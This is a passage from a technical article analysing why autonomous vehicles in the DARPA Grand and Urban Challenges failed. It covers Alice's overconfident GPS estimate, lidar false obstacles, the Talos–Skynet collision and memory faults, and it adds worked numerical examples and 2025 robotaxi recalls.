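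Alice knocked the barrier over and damaged its steering gearbox. DARPA's pause and the van's own fault detection stopped it at almost the same moment. Once the van was standing still again, the filter moved its position estimate another 9.5 metres, to a point close to the van's true location outside the corridor. Cremean notes that this estimate was accurate but came thirty seconds too late. DARPA disabled the van. Rasmussen, Stewart and colleagues report in *Alice* that it was about 8 miles into the race.

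Nearly all of this comes from Caltech's own engineers, but an outside account fits it. University of Florida's *UF robot car, though not a winner, turns in exciting performance* (2005) reports that members of a rival team, who had gone to the embankment to watch their own car pass, saw Alice turn suddenly to the right, knock over the barrier and start up the slope. The direction matches Caltech's account, since a van heading south goes right when it strays west. The turn looked sudden to the spectators, but the logs suggest that Alice followed a slightly skewed line for several seconds.

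Besides the position error and the failed lidars, Cremean lists two other problems: the vehicle had no system-wide response to the lidar failure, and its software allowed high speeds based on long-range data when its position was uncertain. He adds that another lidar, which pointed straight ahead from the bumper and had a range of up to 80 metres, could have kept the barriers in view throughout the approach, but the team used it only to find the edges of the road.

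### Why a poor fix can look like a settled estimate

The error in Alice's check is easy to reproduce with one dimension and invented numbers. Suppose the car's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and a new fix lies 3 metres away. The usual check of whether normal errors could explain such a gap divides its square by the sum of the two squared uncertainties:

*d*² = (fix − estimate)² / (*P* + *R*)

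If both uncertainties are estimated correctly and the errors follow a normal distribution, *d*² stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases. A 95% test therefore rejects any fix with a higher value, including one good fix in 20.

| | Receiver states 0.5 m | Receiver states 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| *P* + *R* | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 25 = 25.25 |
| *d*² | 9 / 0.5 = 18 | 9 / 25.25 = 0.36 |
| 95% test | Rejects the fix | Accepts the fix |
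| *K* | Not used | 0.25 / 25.25 = 0.01 |
| Movement of the estimate | None | 3 cm |

Both fixes lie 3 metres from the estimate, but only the less precise one passes the test. The test passes it correctly, because a 3-metre gap is unremarkable for a receiver accurate only to 5 metres. But the accepted fix moves the estimate by only 3 cm, about as little as if the estimate were already correct. A program that treats small movements as a sign of convergence would let the car go.

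Further fixes correct the estimate slowly. If the car stands still and the receiver keeps reporting the same point, the estimate has covered a fraction *n*/(*n* + 100) of the distance after *n* fixes. At ten fixes a second, it has moved 0.7 of the 3 metres after three seconds. It needs ten seconds to get halfway and 50 seconds to come within half a metre. These times assume that the errors in successive fixes are independent. Reflections or interference can shift a whole series of fixes in the same direction, and the filter would then calculate a steadily smaller uncertainty for a wrong position.

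The slow movement also depends on *P* being too small. If the car had drifted for a minute and the filter had correctly reported an uncertainty of 4 metres, *P* would be 16 and *K* about 0.39. The same imprecise fix would then move the estimate by 1.2 metres at once, and no program could treat that as a settled position. Cremean wrote that the van Alice "had high confidence in an erroneous state estimate". For the same reason, Overbot's narrowing corridor might not have saved Alice.

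### When it is safe to drive off again

Before the vehicle resumes, the software should check that its position estimate is accurate enough for the road ahead, which a steady estimate doesn't guarantee. A van 2 metres wide in the median corridor of 2005 had about 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the receiver reports an error of 5 metres, its agreement with the estimate doesn't show that the van will fit. The software should therefore require both the receiver and the filter to report errors well below the spare room, and should check that the remaining gap between fix and estimate is small in metres. Both conditions should hold long enough to outlast a brief disturbance.

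A car has to check its heading separately from its position, because fixes from a single antenna on a stationary car contain no information about which way the car points. The position estimate can converge while the heading stays wrong. A car with one antenna has to creep forward a few metres and compare the direction in which the fixes move with its estimated heading. Some systems use two antennas set apart, which can measure heading without moving the car while the signals are good.

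Alice's logs contained a hint of this kind. At low speed, a van's rear axle moves almost exactly in the direction the van points. In the last seconds before the crash, the estimated direction of movement and the estimated heading differed by about 4 degrees on average. Neither matched the true direction, but the difference alone showed that something in the estimate was wrong. Only the full test data could show whether a 4-degree alarm would also have gone off constantly in normal driving.

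The best check uses a sensor that doesn't depend on satellites. A 30-metre row of barriers mapped with a heading error of 6 degrees is 3 metres out of place at its far end. The corridor on that stretch ran parallel to the barriers, so software that compared the direction of the corridor with that of the mapped barriers could have detected the mismatch before the van gathered speed. Cremean's proposals for future work include perception systems that detect such conflicts between sensor data and the car's internal model.

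All these conditions could keep a car waiting a long time under a power line, so a team in a ten-hour race with a prize for the fastest car had reason to set them loosely. Alice would have needed to wait perhaps half a minute more, judging by how soon its position estimate became accurate after the crash, but nobody can know whether the signals would have improved as quickly where it first stopped.

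### Positioning errors in 2007

Two years later, position errors still affected cars that finished the race. Urmson and colleagues report that Odin, the Virginia Tech car that came third, had a significant GPS error and drove partly off the road for short periods. They don't give the error's size or cause. They built the winning car, so this is a rival's account, but they were at the race and also report their own car's mistakes.

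There is less evidence about Knight Rider, the University of Central Florida's car. DARPA says that it pulled off the road and into a carport before officials removed it, while Xconomy's *Despite Strong Showing, MIT Team Finishes Out of the Money* reports that it drove into a house. Neither gives a cause. A GPS fault that put the car's estimated position off by several metres could have sent it into a carport, but so could software that mistook a driveway for a lane.

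Boss, the eventual winner, reportedly had GPS trouble at the start because of interference from a giant video screen. Koshzow's article in Carnegie Mellon's magazine confirms that officials had seeded Boss first and that it stood in the starting chute closest to the screen. The finishing times also suggest a delay, since they imply that Boss started roughly 20 minutes after Stanford's Junior, unless the official times leave out pauses. But neither DARPA's account of the day nor the 2009 article by Urmson and colleagues mentions interference, so the screen remains a plausible explanation that these sources don't firmly support.

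How much a GPS error mattered in 2007 depended on how a car found its lane. At a press conference after the race, the leaders of the winning teams said they had programmed in the GPS coordinates of points along the course, which DARPA allowed. MIT's engineers had expected very little GPS, since tall buildings block it and an enemy can jam it. Their car relied first on lidar, radar and cameras and kept GPS as a backup, as the team's John Leonard explained in MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007). Any position error puts a car that follows stored coordinates in the wrong place on the road. Steering by what the sensors detect reduces that risk but makes the car more vulnerable to misreading the scene. MIT came fourth, but the cars differed in many other ways, so one race can't show that its approach to positioning was the reason.

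Boss combined its GPS and inertial system with a pair of lidars that pointed down at the road and detected lane markings. Its software compared these with the markings on a stored map to correct the car's position across the lane, even when the satellite fix was inaccurate.

### Matching lidar scans to a map

Robotaxis that carry lidar, such as Waymo's, have taken this idea much further. The operator first drives the streets with survey cars and builds a detailed three-dimensional map of kerbs, walls, poles and lane markings. In service, the software predicts the car's position from wheel and inertial data and lays the latest lidar scan over the map at that point. It then tries small shifts and rotations to find the closest fit, and feeds the resulting position into a Kalman filter much as it would a satellite fix. In a street with plenty of fixed objects, the position is typically accurate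 to around 10 cm, and the method works under bridges and between tall buildings. GPS still helps at start-up, when the software has to find the right part of the map.

Matching scans to a map avoids the weaknesses of satellite signals but has others. In a long tunnel with smooth walls, a scan fits the map equally well at many points along the road, so the match gives the car's heading and its distance from each wall but not how far it has travelled. On a street with rows of identical pillars or parked cars, the software may place the car one pillar or one parked car too far along. Roadworks, snow banks and new buildings make the map out of date, and a lorry alongside can hide most of the walls the software uses.

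If the scan lines up neatly with the wrong pillar, the software may also report a small error for a position that is metres off, the same fault that RASCAL had with GPS. In the tunnel, the software should report a different error for each direction, perhaps 10 cm across the road and several metres along it. If it reports 10 cm for both, the filter will keep correcting the distance travelled towards a value that the scan cannot support, and will give too little weight to the wheel sensors, which were probably right.

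On the stretch where Alice crashed, lidar matching against the row of concrete barriers would have given a poor estimate of how far along the row the car was, but a good estimate of its distance from the row and its angle of approach. Alice had both the distance and the angle wrong. However, matching would have required a map of the barriers made in advance, and DARPA kept the course secret until two hours before the start.

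## Telling real obstacles from false ones

A lidar reading gives only the direction and distance of whatever reflected the laser pulse, so a rock, a bush and a cloud of dust 20 metres ahead can all produce the same reading. The software has to use the height, shape and movement of many readings to infer whether the car can drive there. The car brakes or swerves needlessly when the software marks harmless ground as blocked, and it hits any real obstacle the software marks as harmless. Engineers usually have to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

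### Why one reading can mean several things

Height is the most common test for an obstacle, but a tuft of grass can be as tall as a rock. In a camera image, a shadow across a track can look like a ditch because both are darker than the ground around them.

Bouncing makes a car detect false obstacles even on bare, flat ground. Stanley's lidars pointed down at the road up to 30 metres ahead, according to Thrun in *Stanley*. At that distance, an error of half a degree in the car's estimated pitch (how far its nose points up or down) moves a reading up or down by about 26 cm. If the car hits a bump and the pitch estimate is briefly wrong, two scans of the same patch of road come out at different heights, and the software finds a step that isn't there. A constant error wouldn't cause this, because it would move neighbouring readings equally. Stanley treated height differences above 15 cm as obstacles,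 so a brief error of half a degree was enough to make it detect one on an empty road.

Apparent movement can be just as misleading. When a car passes a narrow gap, its lidar measures only a small patch of the wall behind the gap, and the patch shifts as the car moves. Fletcher and colleagues show a case in which MIT's Talos registered such a patch as a vehicle driving the other way.

### What a threshold can and cannot do

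Some invented numbers show how a height threshold exchanges one error for the other. Suppose the measured step on flat ground varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the measured height of a 20 cm rock varies by the same amount around 20 cm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the error rates for a single measurement are:

| Threshold | Flat ground marked as an obstacle | 20 cm rock missed |
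|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 15 cm | 0.13% | 16% |
| 20 cm | 0.003% | 50% |

With 5 cm of noise, no threshold makes both rates small. Halving the noise to 2.5 cm would reduce both rates to 0.003% at the 10 cm threshold.

Even a low rate of false obstacles adds up over a race. A car that checks the road ten times a second for seven hours, roughly Stanley's winning time, processes 252,000 frames, or sets of sensor readings. If 0.01% of them contain a false obstacle, the car makes about 25 needless stops.

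A common remedy is to react only when an obstacle appears in three frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.0001³, or one in a trillion, and the car would stop needlessly about once in four million races. But many causes of false obstacles, such as bushes and dust clouds, last much longer than a tenth of a second, so they are still there in the next frame. If five of the 25 false obstacles have causes like these, the rule removes the other 20, but the car still stops five times.

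The rule also delays the response to real obstacles. When the sensor detects the obstacle in every frame, the two extra frames take 0.2 seconds, and a car at 30 mph covers 2.7 metres in that time. But if a thin post shows up in only half the frames, at random, the software needs 14 frames on average to get three in a row, and the car covers about 19 metres. Stanley's lidar map reached only about 22 metres ahead.

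Designers can also make a false alarm less disruptive. When Stanley's camera could not confirm a clear road beyond the lidars' range, the car slowed to 25 mph, a speed at which the lidars alone could detect obstacles in time. Slowing from 35 to 25 mph for 100 metres adds about two and a half seconds, so the camera software could raise far more false alarms than would be acceptable from a program that stops the car. Thrun reports that the camera limited Stanley to 25 mph for 13.1% of the race distance.

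The Stanford team had planned to use its radar in the same way, but during the qualifying event the radar's USB software sometimes froze the computer that received the data. The team judged large obstacles unlikely on the fast stretches, so it raced without the radar, accepting a slightly higher risk of missing an obstacle to avoid the more likely problem of a frozen computer.

### Bushes, fences and wire in 2004

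Both errors ended runs in the first race. TerraMax, the truck that kept backing away from bushes, could probably have driven over them. It was a 32,000-pound (14.5-tonne) military vehicle entered by Ohio State University and the truck maker Oshkosh. According to Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert*, it stopped on its own.

The same truck had hit a stationary vehicle in qualifying a few days earlier, according to *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004), an analysis from the rival Team Overbot. If TerraMax's engineers then made its obstacle detection more sensitive, that would explain the trouble with the bushes, but the two events may be unrelated.

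Other cars missed things that should have stopped them. The first few miles of the course led through four gates, each about 12 feet wide, so the cars had to detect the fences on either side. DARPA records that Team CIMAR's vehicle ran into wire at mile 0.45 and became completely tangled. Caltech's Bob, a Chevrolet Tahoe, left the course at mile 1.3 and went through a fence, then tried to return to the road but could not get back through the fence. Caltech's *Autonomous Racing* (2005) reports that Bob got tangled in barbed wire.

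Wire is hard for a lidar to detect because a strand a few millimetres thick fills only a small part of the laser beam, and most of the light travels on to the ground behind it. Lidars of that period also left gaps between readings. Stanley's took a reading every half degree, so neighbouring readings were 17 cm apart at 20 metres.

CIMAR's run is the clearer example of a missed obstacle. Bob veered off the course before it reached the fence, so its first error may have been in estimating its position or in steering. Sandstorm, which went furthest that day, also hit fences and poles before its final crash. Its team told Popular Science that the sensing systems had not fully recovered from a rollover ten days before the race.

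Caltech's next car, Alice, made both errors in one short run. DARPA officials visited the team in May 2005 and watched the van drive a test course in a racetrack car park. On its third run, Caltech reports, Alice crushed a trash can and stopped for an obstacle that did not exist. A higher threshold for detecting obstacles might have prevented the stop but would have made the collision more likely.

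### How Stanley allowed for pitch and timing errors

After the 2004 race, Nagle concluded that single-line lidars could not solve the problem. Such a lidar measures one thin strip of ground at a time, and the software has to assemble the strips into a surface while the car moves. A long-range scanner measures each point only once, from far away and at a very shallow angle. The difficulty was real, but Stanley won the next race with five single-line lidars, so Nagle's conclusion was wrong.

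In the Stanford engineers' test data, the plain 15 cm rule wrongly marked as obstacles 12.6% of the ground they knew to be drivable. More accurate equipment for measuring the car's position and pitch would have prevented this, but it cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team looked for a pattern in the errors instead.

The Stanford team compared the false steps on flat ground with the time between the two readings that produced them. Readings taken almost together nearly agreed, because the pitch error had hardly changed between them, while the large false steps came from readings taken further apart. Stanley's software therefore assumed that the variance of the height error (the square of its standard deviation) increased in proportion to the time between readings.

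Suppose the standard deviation is 10 cm for readings one second apart. It is then 5 cm for a quarter of a second and 1 cm for a hundredth. If the software marks an obstacle only when it is 95% certain that the true step exceeds 15 cm, the measured step has to exceed 15 cm plus 1.64 standard deviations:

| Time between readings | Standard deviation | Measured step needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1 cm | 17 cm |
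| 0.25 s | 5 cm | 23 cm |
| 1 s | 10 cm | 31 cm |

With these invented values, a 26 cm step counts as an obstacle if the readings are a quarter of a second apart, but not if they are a second apart. The car still usually marks a real rock, because some readings of the rock's top and of the ground beside it come within a few hundredths of a second of each other.

The team used a program to set the height limit, the required confidence and the error model's parameters. First, a person drove the car only over clear ground, and the team labelled everything under the car's path as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacles. The program then changed the values one at a time and kept each change that brought the map closer to the labels.

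On separate test data, tuning the rule cut the share of drivable ground marked as an obstacle from 12.6% to 0.002%. A track 2 metres wide along the 132-mile course covers about 425,000 square metres. If the desert resembled the test ground, the original rule would have wrongly blocked about 54,000 square metres of that track, and the tuned rule about 8.5.

The published figures are much less informative about missed obstacles. The software marked 22.6% of the roadside strips as obstacles before the change and 22.0% afterwards, so the improvement apparently did not come from ignoring obstacles. But most of the ground in the strips was flat and drivable despite its label, so the rate doesn't show how many real obstacles the software missed. Thrun, Montemerlo and Aron (2006), in *Probabilistic Terrain Analysis For High-Speed Desert Driving*, claim nearly 100% accuracy in identifying obstacles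 at up to 35 mph. The best support for that claim is Stanley's record in qualifying, where it hit nothing and was the only car to clear all 50 gates in every run.

The method relied on accurate timestamps, which it did not always get in the race. Stanley's lidar data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each, nearly always between miles 22 and 35. The late data received wrong timestamps, so the software misplaced the readings and based its allowance for error on the wrong interval.

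False obstacles on the map made Stanley swerve sharply four times, once onto the bank of earth beside the road and once on an open lake bed with nothing in the way. Thrun reports that the car was never in danger and mainly lost time. This was partly because of where the stalls occurred. On Beer Bottle Pass, the steep descent near the finish, the team suspected that driving 66 cm further left would have been fatal in many places.

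### Talos and the 3 m/s limit

Talos's engineers had to set a threshold for speed as well. Their first program classified any object of about the right size as a car, so it mistook many other objects for cars in cluttered streets. A later version also used the object's distance from a lane. In one test, sensor noise made the software briefly lose track of a car waiting at an intersection. When the car reappeared, the software gave it a new ID number and treated it as a new arrival, so Talos went first when it should have waited.

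The team then gave up trying to recognise vehicles. In the race, Talos's software classed every obstacle it detected as static or moving, with a threshold of 3 m/s. The car's main lidar delivered 15 frames a second, so a wall whose visible part shifted by 20 cm between frames would appear to move at 3 m/s. A much lower threshold would therefore have produced many false cars. Averaging over more frames would have reduced the error but delayed the detection of real cars.

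Talos's software closed off an area in front of every obstacle it classified as moving, and the area grew with the obstacle's speed. It closed off no such area in front of static ones, so the planner could choose a path directly across the front of a car that was moving at 2 m/s but classified as static.

### The collision with Caroline

Twice during the final, Talos encountered Caroline, the entry of the Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany, which Rauskolb, Cornelsen and colleagues describe in *Caroline* (2008). About two hours into the race, Caroline turned left across Talos's path. Talos's software registered Caroline as a moving obstacle, predicted which exit it was heading for and brought Talos to an emergency stop. DARPA paused both cars, and they did not touch.

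An hour later, Talos and Caroline met again in an open area without marked lanes. Caroline was stopped near the exit Talos was heading for. Talos first planned a path around Caroline's chase vehicle. When the chase vehicle drove away, Talos switched to a more direct route, with the area's fence on its left and Caroline on its right.

Caroline then began to drive towards Talos, too slowly for Talos's software to classify it as moving. Talos therefore treated Caroline as stationary and repeatedly adjusted its path to squeeze past on the left. Just before contact, Caroline's advance blocked the planned path and Talos began an emergency stop, but both cars were still moving when they collided. DARPA paused both cars and retired Caroline shortly afterwards.

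Fletcher and colleagues reconstructed this mainly from Talos's data, so their account explains Talos's behaviour better than Caroline's. They leave open why Caroline drove towards another car.

Two close calls fit the same pattern. About four hours into the race, Virginia Tech's Odin stopped as it entered an intersection where Talos was waiting. Talos estimated how soon an approaching car would reach it by dividing the distance by the closing speed. This gave an infinite time for a stopped car, so Talos pulled out, and Odin started at the same time. Odin accelerated quickly enough for Talos to classify it as moving, and Talos braked and turned hard left. Later in the race, the University of Pennsylvania's Ben also stopped at an intersection, then crept forward while Talos was turning in front of it. Talos treated Ben as a static obstacle and completed the turn, and Ben stopped again.

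### The collision with Skynet

About four and a half hours into the race, Cornell's Skynet reached the entrance to the course's main circuit, followed by its chase vehicle and then Talos. Skynet drove about two car lengths into the intersection and stopped. It backed up almost to the stop line, moved forward a car length and stopped again. Talos passed the chase vehicle on the left, waited at the stop line and drove out beside Skynet. When Talos was nearly past, it turned right, close in front of Skynet, just as Skynet moved forward.

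Skynet's erratic driving began with false obstacles. Its software had drawn the edges of the lane as straight lines between DARPA's waypoints, which cut off part of the lane at this sharp turn. Concrete barriers took up much of the remaining space. The narrow lane forced the car to drive close to the barriers, and its lidars and radars produced more false detections within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Small changes in the readings repeatedly made the path look blocked, and the car braked each time.

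Then the software assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object, which placed a false obstacle in the lane. It removed the obstacle after about two seconds, but the planner had already classified the lane as blocked. Skynet reversed to try the turn again, classified the path as blocked a second time and waited. As Talos pulled alongside, another small change in the readings made the path look clear, and Skynet drove off.

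Skynet's software ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane the software had drawn and was not yet in front of the car. The lidars on Skynet's sides scanned vertically and gave only a rough position for Talos and no speed. Skynet's front lidars detected Talos as a moving obstacle one second before impact. By then Skynet had concrete barriers on its right and Talos on its left, so it had no room to avoid the collision.

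Talos should have been waiting in the queue, but the software bug that widened its lane by 3 metres let it pass the chase vehicle as if that vehicle were parked. At the intersection, the software checked for traffic from the left, found none and planned a path round Skynet. It also had a rule that obstacles inside an intersection needed no extra clearance in front or behind, because the team expected them to be signposts, traffic islands or overhanging trees.

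Skynet moved forward at 1.5 m/s, too slowly for Talos's software to predict its path. The gap narrowed until, 0.55 seconds before impact, Talos had no safe path left. Its emergency plan was to brake while keeping the steering of the last good path, which turned right, towards Skynet. DARPA paused Talos 0.4 seconds before impact, but Talos was still moving at 1.5 m/s when the cars touched. Both had only minor scrapes and later finished the race.

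Talos was travelling at 2 m/s shortly before the collision. A car braking at 5 m/s² stops from that speed within 40 cm, so predicting Skynet's movement even one second earlier would probably have prevented it.

### Each team's share and the proposed remedies

The joint paper attributes four of the seven contributing factors to Talos and three to Skynet:

| Car | Contributing factor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
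| Talos | A bug made the lane 3 metres too wide | More complete testing |
| Talos | The software could not track slow objects | Recognise vehicles by appearance as well as by movement |
| Talos | It did not expect a stationary vehicle to start moving | Keep clear of the space in front of it, or have vehicles broadcast their intentions |
| Talos | Staying in lane took priority over keeping its distance | Let the car cross lane boundaries to avoid a collision |
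| Skynet | Wrongly assigned readings created false obstacles | No specific fix, as the teams considered this a difficult trade-off |
| Skynet | It made no allowance for a car moving beside it | Broadcast intentions, with cautious assumptions about other cars |
| Skynet | Its model of the lane was too narrow | Maps with more detail about the road and its edges |

To handle noisy lidar data, Cornell's software calculated which readings most probably belonged to which object, and it sometimes created an object that did not exist. MIT's software reported movement only when it was unmistakable, so it missed slow cars. In the collision, Cornell's car, Skynet, stayed in the intersection because it detected a false obstacle, and MIT's car, Talos, drove across its front because it missed Skynet's movement. The bug was the only factor in the collision that was simple to fix.

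Recognising vehicles by appearance would have helped only partly. When the researchers ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded data after the race, it found Skynet and the chase vehicle in only some frames and also reported vehicles among the trees. Several other teams' software recorded whether a stopped object had moved earlier and, if it had, continued to treat it as a vehicle. With Talos's 3 m/s limit, however, this method would have missed a car that had only crept forward while in Talos's view.

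Even perfect recognition would not have shown whether a stopped car was about to drive off, because such a car looks much like a parked one. Human drivers deal with this by staying out of the way. Earlier in the race, DARPA had paused Skynet in the oncoming lane, and the driver of an approaching chase vehicle went up onto the kerb to get past, although there was enough room on the road. The driver evidently did not trust Skynet to remain still. Drivers of the traffic cars told DARPA that they watched the robots' front wheels because they could not make eye contact.

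A rule that always kept a robot car clear of stationary vehicles would be safer but would make it slow on a street lined with parked cars. The car could relax the rule for vehicles equipped to broadcast their intentions. This would not help with older cars, and the software would still have to allow for false or missing messages.

### Robotaxi recalls in 2025

Commercial robotaxis still misjudge thin barriers and slow cars. In May 2025 Waymo filed a recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covering the software of 1,212 robotaxis, after a series of minor collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. No one was hurt. NHTSA had been investigating since the previous year, and Waymo had installed a software update before filing the recall. Like the wire in 2004, a chain across a driveway is hard to detect partly because it reflects little light and the sensors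 can detect open road behind it.

That same month Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled the software of 270 vehicles after a collision in Las Vegas. A car had approached the road from a driveway, and the robotaxi's software predicted that it would keep going. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked too late to avoid it. Talos's software had made the opposite mistake with Skynet, assuming that a car about to move would stay still.

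## Values and conditions the designers did not plan for

A robot car can also stop or crash while its sensors work and its map of the surroundings is correct. The cause may be a badly chosen number in the software, a forgotten setting, or a situation that lasts longer than any test did. Checks on the sensor data are little help with these failures.

### A throttle limit on a steep hill

In the 2004 race, the Golem Group's truck stood on a hill with its engine running. The team attributed this to an overly cautious safety limit it had set on the throttle (Mason, Radford and colleagues, 2007, *The Golem Group / UCLA Autonomous Ground Vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge*). According to Nagle, officials disabled the truck after it had tried for 50 minutes.

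On a slope at angle *θ*, gravity pulls a truck of mass *m* backwards with a force of *mg* sin *θ*, and the engine must supply at least that much force at the wheels. For a 2,500 kg truck, this force is about 2,400 newtons on a 10% slope and 5,900 on a 25% slope. If the throttle limit allows 4,000 newtons, the truck can climb slopes of up to about 16%. A team that tests only on gentler hills would not discover the limit.

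A throttle limit is usually meant to keep the vehicle from going too fast. A speed limit does that directly and leaves the engine's full force available on a hill. The software can also raise the throttle limit in steps when the throttle command stays at the limit and the vehicle remains below its target speed. But a vehicle pushing against a rock shows the same pattern, and more throttle would make things worse. The measured pitch helps distinguish a hill from a rock, because it shows whether the slope is steep enough to explain the low speed.

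The group's next truck, Golem 2, had a similar problem in its position filter. A truck can't jump 2 metres sideways in a twentieth of a second, so the software limited the sideways correction from any one GPS fix to six inches. Sometimes the fixes were good but the position estimate was wrong, and the limit then kept the estimate far off for a long time. The team replaced the fixed limit with one that depended on the average gap between the fixes and the estimate over the previous two seconds.

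### Golem 2's memory

Golem 2 was one of the fastest vehicles in the 2005 race. It had driven 22 miles in just under an hour when its control program ran out of memory and crashed. The truck left the course at high speed. DARPA's pause command had no effect, because the truck needed working software to carry it out, and the observers held off on sending the disable command in case the truck recovered. The truck went more than half a mile through the desert before the shaking pulled connectors out of the fuse box and stopped the engine.

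The cause usually suspected in such a crash is a memory leak, in which a program keeps requesting memory and never returns it. A leak of 1 MB a second fills 2 GB in about 34 minutes. A ten-minute test leaks only 600 MB and ends without symptoms.

Golem 2 had a different fault that was harder to find. At the start, the program reserved large blocks of memory for obstacles, paths and past sensor readings, and it reserved too much. Each place on the map had its own position in the memory block, so driving over the same ground again used the same positions. The fault therefore caused no trouble until the truck had covered a lot of new ground.

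This invented example compares the two faults on a computer with 2 GB of free memory. One program leaks 1 MB a second, and the other uses 100 MB for each mile of new ground.

| Test drive | Leak over time | Memory for new ground |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes on a 2.5-mile course | 600 MB used | 250 MB used |
| 2 hours of laps on a 1-mile track | Crash after 34 minutes | 100 MB used |
| 10 miles of new desert in 30 minutes | 1,800 MB used | 1,000 MB used |
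| 22 miles of new desert in an hour | Crash after 34 minutes | Crash after 20 miles |

Golem 2's longest desert tests had been about 10 miles. Mason and colleagues write that an endurance test on a track would probably have missed the fault too, so a longer test would have helped only if the car had driven over new ground.

Golem 2's laptop ran Linux, which normally lets a program reserve more memory than the computer has and supplies the real memory only when the program first writes to it. This may be why the program started without an error. It fits the team's description, though the team doesn't say so. A simple guard is to write to every part of the reserved memory before the car moves, so that a program that needs too much fails in the garage. The team could also feed its software simulated or recorded data, and a simulated drive of 130 miles might have exposed the fault without driving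 the car.

### Princeton's old obstacles

Prospect Eleven, Princeton University's entry, was a GMC pickup that detected obstacles with a single pair of stereo cameras. Its software matched every new detection against a list of known obstacles, so each entry added work. The software was supposed to remove obstacles once the truck had passed them. The team reports in its paper, reprinted in *The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge* (Buehler, Iagnemma and Singh, 2007), that the program never removed them completely. After about 9.4 miles it was tracking thousands of obstacles that no longer mattered. By then the control programs, which normally ran 16 to 20 times a second, were running only 0.3 times a second.

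At 20 mph, a car travels about half a metre between steering corrections at the normal rate and 30 metres at the slow rate. If it heads 5 degrees off course for those 30 metres, it ends up 2.6 metres to one side, which would put it outside the corridor on much of the 2005 course. Prospect Eleven's steering became unstable, and DARPA disabled the truck.

The team wrote its control software in C#, which automatically frees the memory of any object the program no longer refers to. Team member Bryan Cattle explained that each obstacle had subscribed to notifications of an event in the program. Deleting an obstacle from the list did not cancel its subscription, so the program still referred to the obstacle and its memory stayed in use. The subscriptions may also explain the slowdown, since the program would have kept notifying every old obstacle.

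The team had seen warnings. In *C# Memory Leak Torpedoed Princeton's DARPA Chances*, nil0lab quotes Cattle as recalling that the computer slowed down only after 40 minutes to an hour of driving. In the fourth qualifying run, the software ran slowly, the steering became unstable, and the truck cleared only 8 of the 50 gates. The paper attributes this to the same bug and to unneeded programs left running. The fifth run was almost perfect, but it lasted only 12 minutes, so it was weak evidence against a fault that usually took more than half an hour to appear.

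According to *2005 Grand Challenge*, a paper by Princeton's autonomous vehicle group (PAVE), the team fixed the bug by changing one line of code in three places. In an endorsement of the software tool that had found the bug, Cattle wrote that the truck then drove 300 miles in the Mojave Desert over three days, and that with the fix it would most likely have finished the race. His claim about the race is open to doubt because, according to the paper, the link between the GPS unit and the guidance computer failed shortly before Beer Bottle Pass when the team tried the course again on 31 October. The team acknowledges that this would have ended a run without people aboard.

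A short test can reveal this kind of fault if the engineers record memory use, the length of each list and the time each control cycle takes. If a program's memory use grows steadily and reaches 600 MB after ten minutes, it will fill 2 GB after 34 minutes at the same rate. The software can limit the number of obstacles it stores by discarding those furthest behind the car. If the control cycle still slows down, the car has to slow down too. At 0.3 cycles a second, a car that must correct its course every half metre could go no faster than 15 cm a second, so in practice it should stop.

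Heat can build up unnoticed in the same way. CajunBot, a six-wheeled all-terrain vehicle in the 2005 race, had to wait for about 50 minutes, and its brake motor burned out. A motor that holds a brake on by force draws current for the whole pause, so a test with pauses of a minute or two would not have shown the problem. A mechanical catch or a spring-applied brake would hold the vehicle without current.

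### Settings left wrong at the start

The Blue Team from Berkeley brought a self-balancing motorcycle to the 2004 race. According to Nagle, a member of a rival team, it fell over because the operator had forgotten to switch on the balancing gyro. DARPA's results list the motorcycle only as withdrawn before the start.

Nobody could have corrected the mistake once the motorcycle was released. If its centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the ground and it starts with a lean of 1 degree, it falls to 45 degrees in little more than a second, so the check has to come before release. The drive motor could stay locked until the gyro reports its normal speed and the motorcycle has balanced for several seconds with someone standing beside it. A paper checklist is cheaper, but a hurried operator can skip a line.

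Setup errors also affected several cars in 2005. In Golem 2's first qualifying run, a missing decimal point in one lidar's calibration made the software detect a cloud of nonexistent obstacles. The truck swerved and knocked down the fence beside the first gate. The problem was made worse because DARPA launched the cars from chutes well outside the marked course. Golem 2's software reacted as if the truck had strayed and widened the area in which the truck could drive. That area was still too wide when the truck reached the gate. The team's engineers wrote that they should have been prepared for this.

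A range check on the calibration values can catch a missing decimal point if the error makes the number implausible. Golem 2 also carried three lidars that scanned vertically. When the vehicle was parked on level tarmac, all three should have measured flat ground, and a sensor with a badly wrong mounting angle would have stood out.

A robot car can do well despite a setup error, which makes the error easy to miss. Prospect Eleven's GPS was misaligned in its first three qualifying runs. The truck hit the first obstacle in the second run, but it cleared all five in the first and third because its cameras detected the physical course markers and kept it on the route.

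Desert Tortoise, from the team Intelligent Vehicle Safety Technologies, started the 2005 race with a road-following program running that should have been off. Just after mile 12, where the route turned left from a wide road onto a narrow track, that program interrupted the turn for about 200 milliseconds. A false obstacle then blocked the planned path, and the car left the road. It got back on the road, but a navigation error ended its run at mile 14. The wrong setting was one of several causes, and perhaps a minor one. A start-up check could have compared every setting with an approved list and kept the car from starting if any differed.

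### Commands that make no sense

A programmer may not think to reject a wrong value that no driver would consider. In Golem 2's fourth qualifying run, the planner chose a path with two sharp 180-degree turns, a loop too tight for any truck. The steering jerked and the truck hit a concrete barrier. Mason and colleagues found that the planner hadn't properly checked all the candidate paths. The planner needed a short test to reject any path the truck couldn't follow before it reached the steering. For a truck that needs a turning radius of 6 metres, that means any path with a curvature above 1/6 per metre.

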